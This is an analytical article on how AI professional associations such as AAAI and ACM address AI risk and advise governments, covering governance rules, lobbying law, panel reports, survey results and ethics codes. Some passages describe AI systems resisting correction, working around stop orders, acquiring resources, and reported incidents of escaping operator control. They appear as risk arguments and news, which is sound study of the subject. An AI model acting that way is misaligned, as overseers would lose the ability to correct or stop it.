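# How professional AI associations inform their members and advise governments and international bodies on AI risk

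## What AI associations are and how they can act

Professional AI associations are bodies that AI researchers and practitioners belong to or run. Some are membership societies that charge dues. Others write technical standards, which are published specifications that companies follow voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to. A few exist mainly to hold a conference. The associations' usual work is publishing journals, awarding prizes and holding meetings where researchers present new work. Since the late 2000s, several have also worked on AI risk, meaning any serious harm AI may cause, now or in future, through error, misuse or loss of human control. They inform their members about these risks and try to bring researchers' knowledge to government agencies, parliaments and international organisations.

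In *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, Chidambaram (2017) divided concerns about AI into immediate and long-term problems and asked for equal attention to both. The immediate problems included biased algorithms and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. The long-term problems included the future of employment and machines whose goals depart from human values.

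Researchers study these harms in two overlapping fields, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics concerns whether the design and use of an AI system are right and fair, and AI safety concerns whether people can keep the system from causing harm. For example, ethics mainly covers a program that marks down job applicants for being women, safety mainly covers a system that works around an order to stop, and both cover autonomous weapons.

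### The main bodies

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the best-known membership society devoted to AI alone. It was founded in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence and now recruits worldwide. Cause IQ's *Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*, a profile compiled from US tax filings, lists 6,422 members at the end of 2023, up from 5,309 two years earlier. About 10,000 people attended the 2026 annual conference in Singapore, according to Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026), an interview with AAAI's executive director, Meredith Ellison. Unless membership has grown by half since 2023, many conference attendees are not members and have no vote in AAAI's affairs.

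The International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) is a non-profit corporation that has held a conference since 1969, at first every second year and since 2016 every year. A board of trustees drawn largely from past conference chairs runs the organization. IJCAI has no individual members, and researchers take part by submitting papers or attending the conference. They therefore cannot vote on what IJCAI does, and an open letter they launch at the conference commits only those who sign it.

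Two much larger societies include AI researchers among members from many technical fields. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), founded in 1947, has an elected council and about 100,000 members from all areas of computing. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), formed in 1963 by the merger of two older engineering societies, has a board of directors, about half a million members and a large division that develops technical standards. Both employ policy staff, while most specialist AI societies do not.

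The European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), founded in 1982, is a federation of national societies. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 1986, has individual members. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 1981, operates under the national umbrella body for scientific societies, which answers to the party-state.

Writers on AI policy often group professional AI associations with other kinds of organisation. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (DeFranco and Biersmith, 2024) includes a table of "professional and technical societies" that lists an ACM policy committee alongside the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members are companies, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. These organisations answer to different people, which matters when weighing their advice. A company lobby answers to the firms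 that fund it, and a campaign group to its founders and donors. A government institute, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, employs its experts and reports to ministers or agency heads. In a membership society, the researchers choose the leadership, at least formally.

### Ways to inform members and to reach governments

An association can inform its members about AI risk in several ways. It can adopt a code of ethics setting out what it expects of them. It can shape teaching by recommending content for degree courses or running tutorials. It can set conference rules, such as asking each author for an impact statement that describes the work's possible effects on society. It can convene a panel of experts and publish their report, or survey researchers and share the results with members. AAAI also has a quarterly magazine, a podcast and a joint conference with ACM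 on AI, ethics and society. The conference's ninth meeting takes place in Malmö in October 2026.

Associations advise governments and international bodies through more formal routes. When an agency asks the public to comment on a planned rule, an association can submit a written consultation response, which goes on the record. Its experts can testify before a legislative committee. It can nominate members for advisory bodies, where they usually serve in a personal capacity. It can write a technical standard that a regulator later adopts or cites. It can also apply for observer status at an international organisation, which typically lets a delegate attend meetings and sometimes speak, but not vote.

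AAAI used such routes long before it addressed AI risk. Its website lists two policy reports from the 1990s, including a 1994 report to ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on intelligent systems. Its stated activities include "governmental outreach", but only one of its four stated goals, guiding the people who plan and fund research, directly concerns public bodies.

### Who may speak for an association

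An official position is a statement adopted by an association's governing body or an authorized committee. Under the association's rules, anything else circulated in its name has weaker standing.

AAAI's bylaws give all corporate powers to an Executive Council. Its voting members are four officers and twelve elected councillors. Six committee chairs also sit on it, without a vote unless they already hold a voting seat. Regular members elect four councillors each year for three-year terms. Every second year they also elect a president-elect, who serves two years in that post, two as president and two as past president. Student members have no vote. When a majority of the Council is present, a majority of those present can act for the whole society. The Council can act without a meeting only if every member consents in writing. The president is the chief executive and signs documents for the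 corporation once the Council has authorised them. Between elections, five per cent of ordinary members can call a special meeting for any lawful purpose.

None of the seventeen articles in AAAI's bylaws deals specifically with public statements, so they fall under the general rule that the Council, or someone it has delegated the decision to, decides. The president may also set up committees to study an issue and make recommendations to the Council. A committee's report remains advice to AAAI until the Council adopts it, and AAAI's reports on AI risk have tended to carry disclaimers to this effect.

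Some learned societies have detailed written rules on who may speak for them. Under the American Anthropological Association's *Policy and Procedure for Statements*, ordinarily only the president and the executive director may do so. Members, committees and sections can recommend a statement, which must then go through a set procedure. The association's *Section Statements* also allows a section, a subgroup of members with a common specialty, to publish a statement under its own name if it adds a disclaimer that the association as a whole has not reviewed or approved the text. ACM likewise has an approval procedure for its policy committees.

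Statements by an association's officers differ from statements by the association itself. In 2023 a group of current and former AAAI leaders published a letter on managing progress in AI, which AAAI posted on its website. The signatories introduced themselves as researchers who "have served in leadership positions" in the association, without claiming that the Council had voted on the letter. Without a vote, the letter binds neither the next president nor the members, and a member who disagrees has no official position to overturn. A civil servant who receives such a letter may well miss the distinction, and people presumably read it partly because of the signatories' titles.

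### What US tax law allows

AAAI, ACM and IEEE are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. They pay no income tax on their charitable work, and donors can deduct their gifts. In exchange, they must stay out of election campaigns and may not devote a "substantial part" of their activities to trying to influence legislation. AAAI has copied this restriction into its bylaws.

For the IRS, the federal tax agency, legislation includes action by Congress, a state legislature, a local council or a similar body on bills, resolutions and similar items. It also includes public votes such as referendums, but not actions by executive, judicial or administrative bodies.

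How much lobbying is "substantial" depends on which of two tests applies. Under the default test, the IRS considers all the circumstances, including the money spent and the hours worked by paid staff and volunteers, but it has never given a percentage. Alliance for Justice's *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2018), a guide for non-profit organisations, reports that most tax practitioners regard 3 to 5 per cent of overall activity as safe. A charity can lose its tax exemption after one year of excessive lobbying, and managers who knowingly agreed to the spending may personally owe tax on it.

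A charity can instead choose section 501(h) by filing a short form. This replaces the judgement about circumstances with a schedule based on "exempt purpose expenditures", roughly what the charity spends on its mission, including overheads and lobbying but excluding some fundraising costs. The table applies the rates in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* to a society with $8 million of qualifying spending and to AAAI, which had expenses of $4,386,058 in 2024 according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Association For The Advancement Of Artificial Intelligence*. The AAAI column is hypothetical because it assumes that AAAI has chosen the schedule and that all of its spending qualifies.

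| Slice of qualifying spending | Rate | Society spending $8,000,000 | AAAI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| The rest | 5% | $325,000 | $144,303 |
| Lobbying allowed | | $550,000 | $369,303 |

The allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches once it spends $17 million a year. No more than a quarter of the allowance may go on "grassroots" lobbying, meaning appeals to the public to press legislators about a particular bill (Political Law Briefing, 2026). For the $8 million society, that is $137,500. A charity that exceeds its allowance pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, so the same society would owe $25,000 if it spent $650,000 in a year, all of it on direct lobbying. It would lose its exemption only if its lobbying spending over four years averaged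 more than 150 per cent of the allowance, which is $825,000 a year if its total spending stays at $8 million.

The schedule favours small societies. AAAI could devote about 8 per cent of its spending to lobbying. IEEE spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so the $1 million ceiling limits it to well under 1 per cent, and the vaguer default test may allow it to lobby more. The schedule also counts only money. AAAI's president and councillors receive no salary, so the hours they spend on a bill would add little or nothing to the total, but the default test takes those hours into account.

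Much of what an AI association would want to tell a government does not count as lobbying under US tax rules. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025) exempt nonpartisan analysis, study or research that a charity makes available to the public or to officials. Such a study may argue for a position if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. The instructions also exempt answers to written requests for technical advice from a government body or committee, and messages to members about bills that directly concern them, as long as the messages do not urge members to lobby. Comments on agency rules fall outside the definition of legislation, and Alliance for Justice advises charities that neither lobbying test limits them. A charitable association could therefore answer every federal consultation on AI without using any of its lobbying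 allowance, but a letter asking senators to vote for a named AI bill would count as lobbying.

Trade associations, which represent companies and fall under section 501(c)(6), may lobby without limit (Congressional Research Service, 2010). But the law is probably not what keeps AAAI from lobbying more. AAAI spent about $564,000 on salaries in 2024, including executive pay. To use its full hypothetical allowance, it would have to spend about two-thirds of that amount on lobbying.

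### The case for a role and the case against

Chidambaram's paper makes an early case for AI associations advising governments. Most of it argues for a UN regulator for AI that would register laboratories and be funded by a tax on AI companies, but one short paragraph concerns the associations. He wrote that policymakers need continuous contact with researchers to know what the technology can and cannot do, and that AAAI, ACM, ISO and IEEE could work with them at the UN and in national governments. (ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, differs from the others because its members are national standards bodies.) He described position statements on AI from IEEE's American and European policy groups as a welcome start. He did not discuss how an association would choose its experts or who would decide what they said on its behalf.

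DeFranco and Biersmith make the same argument from expertise, that most policymakers lack the technical knowledge to judge whether an AI system is safe and so must depend on experts. DeFranco is a senior member of IEEE and has some stake in the conclusion, but the premise is hard to dispute. However, the argument does not show that governments need associations, because a ministry can hire researchers, commission a university or set up its own institute. An association might add independence from any one company and a membership that crosses borders.

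The evidence on AAAI's independence is mixed. ProPublica's figures show that AAAI earned 90 per cent of its 2024 revenue from its own programmes, chiefly conferences and membership, and reported no contributions from 2022 to 2024, so no single donor could threaten to withdraw. But companies employ many of the people who pay those fees, as well as some of AAAI's leaders. Francesca Rossi, AAAI's president from 2022 to 2024, works at IBM. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University whom the 2024 filing lists as a Council member, joined OpenAI's board that same year. Such ties bring first-hand knowledge of the AI systems concerned, but they also give outsiders reason to ask whose interests shaped the advice.

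Critics also doubt that an association has a view to convey. AI researchers disagree about which risks are serious and what governments should do about them, and a council that wants a statement everyone can accept may produce one that doesn't help anyone make a decision. It is also hard to find out what members think. The survey AAAI used for its panel on the future of AI research had only 475 respondents, according to Association Adviser, while AAAI has more than 6,000 members. Defenders can answer that an honest account of a disagreement is useful to legislators, perhaps more useful than a consensus that leaves out the dissenters.

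AI associations have little power over who works in the field. Doctors and lawyers in most countries need a licence, which a professional body can often take away, but nobody needs to belong to AAAI to build an AI system. The heaviest penalty in its bylaws is expulsion, which requires a hearing and a two-thirds vote of the Council, and an expelled member can still work in AI. Associations have more power over publication, because a conference can reject a paper that breaks its rules and researchers' careers depend on those papers. Their standards can also become mandatory when a legislature or regulator requires companies to follow them.

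## AAAI's reports and letter on AI risk, 2009 to 2025

In 1994 and 1995, AAAI wrote two reports for US government readers, one to ARPA about research and one about intelligent systems in the national information infrastructure. AAAI's list of "past policy reports" includes no later paper. Its leaders have since addressed AI risk through a panel in 2008–09, an open letter in 2023 and a second panel that reported in 2025.

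### The Panel on Long-Term AI Futures

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008, while president of AAAI. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and 23 other researchers joined them. Grosz and Stone (2018), who both sat on the panel, recall in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that Horvitz intended "a largely field-internal reflection on the state of AI", so governments were not the main audience.

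According to AAAI's page on the study, Horvitz charged the panel with considering whether and when machines might match or surpass human abilities, and with responding to fears that people could lose control of them. He also asked it to consider guidelines for research and policies that would constrain how autonomous systems behave. The charge traced the fears partly to the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician and science fiction author Vernor Vinge. Good had proposed that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway rise in machine ability. Vinge later predicted an AI "singularity", a transformation of the world that people could not stop.

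Three focus groups divided the work. David McAllester chaired the group on the pace of progress, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe's group looked at potentially disruptive advances and their timing, and David Waltz's group looked at ethical and legal problems. After some months of email and telephone calls, 19 of the 25 members met on 21–22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

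Molecular biologists had met at the same place in 1975 to agree on how to handle recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman chose the site partly because of that meeting, and they hoped to write something as crisp and accessible to the public as the biologists' report. But they thought the two situations differed, because the biologists had met during a moratorium on their own research and had to decide quickly, whereas AI researchers in 2009 openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

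The panel presented its results to other researchers before the chairs' written report came out in August. Six members presented highlights in a one-hour session at the IJCAI conference in Pasadena on 15 July, with Horvitz and Selman moderating (IJCAI, 2009).

### What the chairs reported

Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised each group's findings in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. On the question that had drawn most public attention, they reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group on control thought that the public, novelists and futurists focused on radical outcomes and overlooked the ordinary difficulties of putting AI to use.

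The panel still supported some of the research that a more worried group would have wanted. Its members agreed that scientists should develop better methods for understanding and verifying the range of things a complex system might do, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" properly, distinguish different kinds of accelerating machine intelligence, and then estimate how likely each kind was and how much harm it might do.

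The control group also recommended that researchers tell people and organisations that the radical outcomes were unlikely, share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" and direct attention to shorter-term problems. But Horvitz and Selman did not set out that rationale in their report, which contains no argument for why an intelligence explosion is improbable, no estimate of its probability and no count of the members who disagreed. The report is good evidence of what a group of prominent researchers believed in 2009, but it gives readers little basis for judging whether they were right.

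The other two groups dealt with more immediate problems. The shorter-term group recommended more research on using AI to protect privacy, on handing control smoothly between people and machines, and on systems that can explain their reasoning and their uncertainties. It also discussed how criminals or hostile governments might misuse AI by building malicious software that learned about a person or an organisation over a long period and then acted in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case, but the panel thought it wise to work on defences before one occurred.

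The ethical and legal group considered systems that make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as medical treatment or the targeting of weapons. It asked who would be liable when such a system caused unforeseen harm. It also asked how people would be affected by interacting with machines that seem to care about them but do not. It recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars to help with these questions.

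Almost all of this advice was for researchers and their funders. The chairs asked nothing of any government or agency. They also proposed no guidelines for research, although the charge had mentioned them.

### Reception

The New York Times reported on the panel in July 2009 under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". The chairs published their text a month later and described nearly the opposite mood. At least one blogger compared the article with AAAI's description of the study and found the panel's official task more ambitious than the article had suggested.

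Critics who took the danger more seriously complained that the panel had not explained its scepticism. One quoted the passage on scepticism online and wrote that nothing the panel had published justified it. The objection is fair based on the published text, though the members may have had good arguments at Asilomar that they did not publish.

Horvitz and Selman wrote in August 2009 that the panel's final report had not yet come out, and it apparently never did. AAAI's page on the panel still offers only the chairs' text and the slides from Pasadena. An academic collection on the singularity republished the text as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). A commentary published with it endorsed the panel's interest in collaboration between people and machines as the most important measure for a good outcome. The commentator was relaxed about the rest and expected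 more and more people to join the effort, mostly for happy reasons.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk, Selman later recalled that the general view in 2009 favoured careful study but saw "no high urgency for immediate action". Warnings then came mostly from outside the field, and panel members found them alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason he gave was that machine perception had begun to work.

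### The Stanford study that followed

The panel's clearest legacy is the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the study "has its roots" in the AAAI panel. Grosz and Stone, who were also involved in the study, give the same account.

Horvitz thought that many of the panel's topics were too large for one meeting and needed a programme that could return to them. He took the proposal to Stanford in early 2014, the university accepted it that June, and the study began in December. A standing committee appoints a new group of experts, typically every five years, to reassess AI and its effects on society, and the study is planned to run for at least a century. Horvitz chose a university as "the most stable and nurturing host". An association whose president changes every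 two years would have found it harder to make such a long commitment.

People from AAAI were still prominent in the study. Grosz, a former AAAI president, was the standing committee's first chair. Stone led the first expert group, whose 17 members drafted much of their report in a single day at AAAI's 2016 conference. The report came out that September. Grosz and Stone say it helped shape a series of workshops that the White House science office sponsored, and that Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak when he announced a national AI strategy in February 2017. They led the project and are not neutral judges of its influence, but both events are specific enough for others to check. The report also recommended that governments at every level acquire more expertise in AI, something the 2009 panel had not done.

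Horvitz's 2014 memo had a section on loss of control, in which he asked whether catastrophic outcomes were possible, how they might arise and what research could make them less likely. He argued that scientists should address such anxieties even if they were unwarranted. The first expert group instead studied life in North American cities in 2030, covering transport, health care, education and five other areas. It left out military uses and general-purpose AI. Grosz and Stone still called general-purpose AI science fiction in 2018. By then, nine years after the panel, neither AAAI nor its Stanford offshoot had published the analysis of an intelligence explosion that some of the panel's members had asked for.

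### The presidents' letter of April 2023

Nineteen past, current and incoming AAAI presidents published an open letter in April 2023. Every president who took office from 1991 onwards signed it, except the one who served from 1997 to 1999. The signatories included Horvitz, Selman and Yolanda Gil. Gil and Selman had worked together on *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019), a plan for research funding. Three signatories gave a company as their affiliation: Francesca Rossi of IBM, Horvitz of Microsoft and Manuela Veloso of JPMorgan Chase's AI research group.

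In the letter, which AAAI hosts on its website, the signatories said they wanted to offer "a balanced perspective". They began with benefits, such as screening for cancer and predicting protein structures, and then listed five concerns: errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for bad actors and effects on jobs. They expected technology to solve part of the problem, since AI could sometimes oversee other systems, and they also saw a place for standards, laws and regulations.

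Most of the letter's requests were for governments and companies. The signatories asked governments to

- give scientists enough resources to study large-scale models
- fund research that combines technical and social questions
- encourage good practice in risk assessment
- "insightfully regulate applications"
- stop criminal uses.

They asked technology companies to give university researchers access to their models, computing resources and expertise, to be transparent about what they build, and to share information on their work on safety, reliability and fairness.

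The signatories asked for more concrete steps from AAAI and its members than from governments. They encouraged the association to expand its work on safety, ethics and social effects, to reward strong research on these subjects and to add tracks on ethics and responsibility to its flagship conferences. AAAI's council could do most of this itself, and the association's sitting president and president-elect were among the signatories.

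Two weeks earlier the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had published a letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. The presidents neither endorsed nor mentioned this demand. A pause would restrict the development of the most powerful models regardless of their later use, whereas the presidents wanted to regulate applications. Their approach would let a laboratory train a larger model but restrict how a hospital, a bank or a police force used it. They also asked for more research on large models, with more academics taking part.

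The letter does not mention loss of human control, extinction or autonomous weapons. The closest it comes is a reference to studying "short-term and longer-term effects of AI on people and society". The omission was almost certainly deliberate, because two of the signatories had chaired a panel on these questions. Most likely, nineteen people with different views signed a text they could all accept. Such a letter shows officials that concern about AI extends well beyond campaigners. It is less useful for deciding what to do, because it proposes no bill, names no agency and sets no deadline, and nobody could later check whether a government had done what it asked.

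### The 2025 panel and its survey

Rossi, the AAAI president who had headed the list of signatories, organized the association's next large study. She chose 24 experienced researchers, who worked with her from summer 2024 to spring 2025 through monthly calls, separate calls for each chapter and one full-day meeting in January 2025. The association published their report on the future of AI research in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Rossi announced it at the association's annual conference, according to *Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025).

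The report's scope was much wider than in 2009. Its 17 chapters cover subjects including reasoning, hardware, sustainability, the role of universities and geopolitics. AI risk is a main subject of the chapter on ethics and safety, and comes up in others. Rossi explained that the panel wrote in non-technical language because it also wanted to reach policymakers, funding agencies, the media and the public.

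Seven members of the 2008–09 panel, including Horvitz and Selman, also sat on the new panel, and eight of the new panel's members had signed the 2023 letter. Another 15 people, five of them from Google, Microsoft or Nvidia, each contributed to one chapter. None of the 40 people gave a Chinese affiliation, which is a weakness in a report with a chapter on geopolitics. In her introduction, Rossi warned that rivalry between countries and companies could restrict access to research and hinder global governance of AI, and she called for international cooperation in response.

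AAAI's staff also ran a survey, which the earlier panel had not done. It had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent a corporate laboratory. North America accounted for 53 per cent of respondents, Asia for 20 per cent and Europe for 19 per cent. Rossi presented the survey as a way to include the opinion of "the entire AAAI community", though at most a small fraction of the members answered it.

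### The case against splitting ethics from safety

Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, chaired the chapter on ethics and safety. They argue that the two fields should work together. They call it a misleading stereotype that ethics researchers study present harms, such as discrimination, while safety researchers study future ones, such as human extinction. AI can already be unsafe, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Building a system with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be morally wrong, so extinction risk is also an ethical issue. Some harms fit both fields equally well, such as when a recommendation system gradually leads its users to believe conspiracy theories.

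They attribute the split to the field's history. AI had gone through several "winters", periods when funding and respect collapsed after researchers promised too much, and academics learned to avoid speculating about the future. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took up the long-term questions. When AI came into wide use, concern about it grew in two separate communities, one focused on machines that might outdo people at everything and the other on harm already taking place. Academic researchers supported the second community somewhat more, and new conferences grew up around it, including the one AAAI runs jointly with ACM.

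Conitzer and Russell then set out the argument that people could lose control of AI. Horvitz and Selman had reported disbelief in loss of control but had not examined the argument for it. People find it very hard to specify an objective completely. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and this included his food. A very capable AI system is therefore likely to pursue an objective that differs from what people want. Continuing to run and acquiring resources would help the system achieve almost any objective, so it would have reason to resist correction, and people might be unable to stop it.

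Conitzer and Russell also address the suspicion, common among researchers who work on present harms, that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem important and to distract from damage they are already doing. They doubt that a company gains much from telling the public that its technology will end humanity. They concede, though, that people who come to see extinction as inevitable may not act at all, and that present harms need attention in any case.

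Conitzer and Russell think recent progress strengthens their case because it has made both sets of problems more pressing. Researchers now have to decide how actual systems should behave, a question that sounded futuristic a few years earlier, and their methods remain brittle. Older worries have also grown. Fraudsters in romance scams use AI to change their faces during live video calls, and researchers have shown that a program meant to avoid toxic molecules will design them if someone reverses its goal. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman knew of no criminal use of this kind. The two communities had also long cooperated against autonomous weapons, and Conitzer and Russell take this as evidence that the division was never complete.

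The argument is convincing on definitions but less so on priorities. Research money, conference places and legislators' time are limited, so a government that agrees discrimination and loss of control are both serious must still decide which to spend more on. The chapter gives little help with that choice. Its section on research challenges consists largely of questions, of which there are more than two dozen. Two directly concern associations: whether conferences should train their reviewers to assess ethical concerns and impact statements, and how best to teach researchers about ethics and safety. Conitzer and Russell don't answer these questions, so the chapter gave AAAI's council no proposal to vote on.

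### What the ethics survey shows

Each chapter ends with a summary of the survey answers on its subject. The ethics chapter gives percentages but not the number of people who answered. Most of the percentages match whole numbers of people only if about 160 people answered, roughly a third of all respondents. The last column of the table is based on that inference.

| Question | Answer | Share | People, if 160 answered |
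|---|---|---|---|
| Most pressing ethical challenges | Misinformation | 75% | 120 |
| | Privacy | 58.75% | 94 |
| | Responsibility | 49.38% | 79 |
| Key strategies for AI safety | Education | 74.38% | 119 |
| | Technical research | 71.88% | 115 |
| | Regulation | 60.62% | 97 |
| Short-term and long-term researchers | Should coordinate more | 55.63% | 89 |
| Ways to encourage collaboration | Joint conferences | 76.25% | 122 |
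| | Multidisciplinary education | 64.38% | 103 |

Respondents could evidently choose several answers to the questions on challenges, strategies and collaboration, since the shares for each question add up to more than 100 per cent. Education was chosen by 22 more respondents than regulation, but because they could choose both, this does not mean that they preferred education. Associations already organise joint conferences and teaching, the two most popular ways to encourage collaboration. Only a little over half of respondents agreed with the chapter's central argument that the two communities should coordinate more, which was less support than regulation received.

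The main difficulty is the sample. People chose whether to take the survey and then which subjects to answer questions on, so those who think AI ethics is a waste of time probably skipped this part. If the 160 had been a random sample, the figure for regulation would have had a margin of error of about 7.6 percentage points either way, but that margin does not account for bias from people choosing whether to answer. Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter on embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies), told readers to keep this bias in mind, as only 31 per cent of respondents had answered his questions. The ethics chapter has no such warning, and its summary refers to "a growing consensus", which a single survey could not show even with a perfect sample.

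The written comments showed more disagreement than the percentages did. Some respondents wanted legal accountability and enforceable safety standards. Others thought AI ethics was too vague and political to achieve much, or argued that new rules would do little good while people ignored the existing ones. One teacher was frustrated that graduates went on to do the opposite of what the world needed.

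Three-quarters of respondents who answered the survey's questions on evaluation, the testing of AI systems, agreed that a lack of rigour was holding back research, but only 58 per cent expected organisations to hesitate to deploy systems without better tests. Karen Myers of SRI International, who chaired that chapter, inferred that respondents were concerned that companies were rushing AI into use without suitable checks. The figures are consistent with that, though nobody asked respondents about it directly.

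### How others used the findings

Journalists focused mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In the survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches", chiefly by adding computing power and data, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* and TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* led with that figure. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the finding to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers, but the hundreds were survey respondents, and the panel consisted of 24 people and a chair.

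*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, quotes the same figure and another that received less attention. Asked to choose, 77 per cent of AAAI's respondents prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly, while the other 23 per cent put AGI first. Neither result measures how dangerous the respondents think AI is. A researcher can doubt that bigger models will lead to AGI and still fear what another method might produce, or what existing systems already make possible.

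AAAI continued to publicise the report after the initial news coverage. Underline's *The Future of AI Research* is a series of recorded webinars about the report, and panel members discussed individual chapters on video for AIhub, a website that explains AI research to the public. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) covered AGI in December, and its *AAAI presidential panel* (2026) covered the gap between public perception and reality in January.

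Both the letter and the report carry disclaimers. A note below the letter describes its views as those of the signatories, which "do not necessarily reflect those of their institutions". The report's findings are described as "opinions of the panel members" and do not represent their institutions or companies. This wording protects employers such as IBM and Microsoft. It is less clear about AAAI, which neither disclaimer names, although the association hosts the letter and its name is in the report's title.

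Despite the disclaimer, a Bloomberg editorial in October 2026 cited the panel as evidence of what experts in general believe. The editorial, which The Korea Times ran on 12 October under the title *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, argued for prudence after a series of incidents in which AI systems had escaped their operators' control. It described predictions of extinction as "far from an expert consensus" and cited the International AI Safety Report, the AAAI Presidential Panel and the Stanford AI Index, without giving a specific page or figure from any of them.

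The claim is literally correct. Conitzer and Russell describe a field that disagrees about catastrophic risk, and their chapter does not estimate its probability. But the editorial used the lack of consensus to reassure readers, and the panel's ethics chapter does not support that reassurance. Its chairs treated the argument about loss of control as serious and wrote that society lacks the technical and regulatory means to deal with AI's ethical and safety risks. The panel had also finished its work about a year and a half before the editorial appeared. The three sources are not entirely separate in origin either, because the AI Index began as a project of the Stanford study that grew out of AAAI's panel of 2008–09.

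AAAI itself appears to have adopted no official position on AI risk in 2025 or 2026. Its home page in autumn 2026 promotes the 2025 panel as an aid to "all AI stakeholders", and the only policy reports in its menu are those of 1994 and 1995. The Executive Council could have voted on a statement without publicising it, but this seems unlikely because a statement meant to advise governments would normally be made public.

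## Informing members through codes, curricula and conference rules

AAAI's leaders have published opinions on AI risk that the association never adopted as its own. Associations have been more willing to take official positions on how their members should behave. ACM and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) have codes of ethics approved by their governing bodies. ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and AAAI jointly write guidelines for computer science degrees, and NeurIPS, a large annual conference on machine learning, has rules about the harm a paper might cause. Respondents to AAAI's 2025 survey favoured education and joint conferences, so researchers seem to welcome at least some of this work, but there is much less evidence on whether it changes what they do.

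### The ACM Code of Ethics

ACM's council adopted the current Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct on 22 June 2018, which makes it an official position. It replaced a version from 1992, when many people in computing still thought of their work as purely technical. ACM requires every member to commit to ethical conduct, and hopes the Code will also guide students, teachers and programmers who never join (ACM, 2018).

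Principle 1.2 of the Code defines harm as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. Professionals who cause harm by accident must undo or reduce it as far as they can. Those who build a system intended to cause harm must ensure the harm is ethically justified, so the Code does not rule out work on weapons or malicious software. A fictional case study in ACM's booklet describes a security team that releases a worm to destroy a web host used mainly by criminals. ACM considers this consistent with the Code, provided the team takes precautions to protect the host's honest customers.

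Principle 1.2 also obliges professionals to report signs of risk in a system. If their managers do nothing, they may have to "blow the whistle", but only after assessing the situation carefully, because a mistaken report can also do harm. ACM can discipline a member who retaliates against someone for reporting a breach of the Code, but it cannot stop an employer from firing a whistleblower.

Under principle 2.5 of the ACM Code, professionals should take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them frequently as people use it, or not deploy it at all. No company can reliably predict everything a large language model will do once millions of people use it, so a developer who followed the Code literally would have to keep reassessing the model for as long as it was in use.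 But ACM does not specify how often to reassess a system, who should do it, or what result should lead to withdrawal.

Two other principles are relevant to large AI systems. If misuse is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to build the system (2.9). Leaders of organisations whose systems become part of society's infrastructure should monitor how society uses them, and if no proper standards of care exist, computing professionals have a duty to see that someone develops them (3.7). None of these principles mentions people losing control of an AI system, but the clause on unpredictable risks is broad enough to cover it.

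### How ACM enforces the Code

The ACM Committee on Professional Ethics publicises the Code and judges complaints about violations. Under the procedures in force in 2022, a complaint normally has to arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation. The committee's chair decides whether it falls within the policy. Staff or committee members then interview the people involved and review documents. ACM tries to finish this work within six months.

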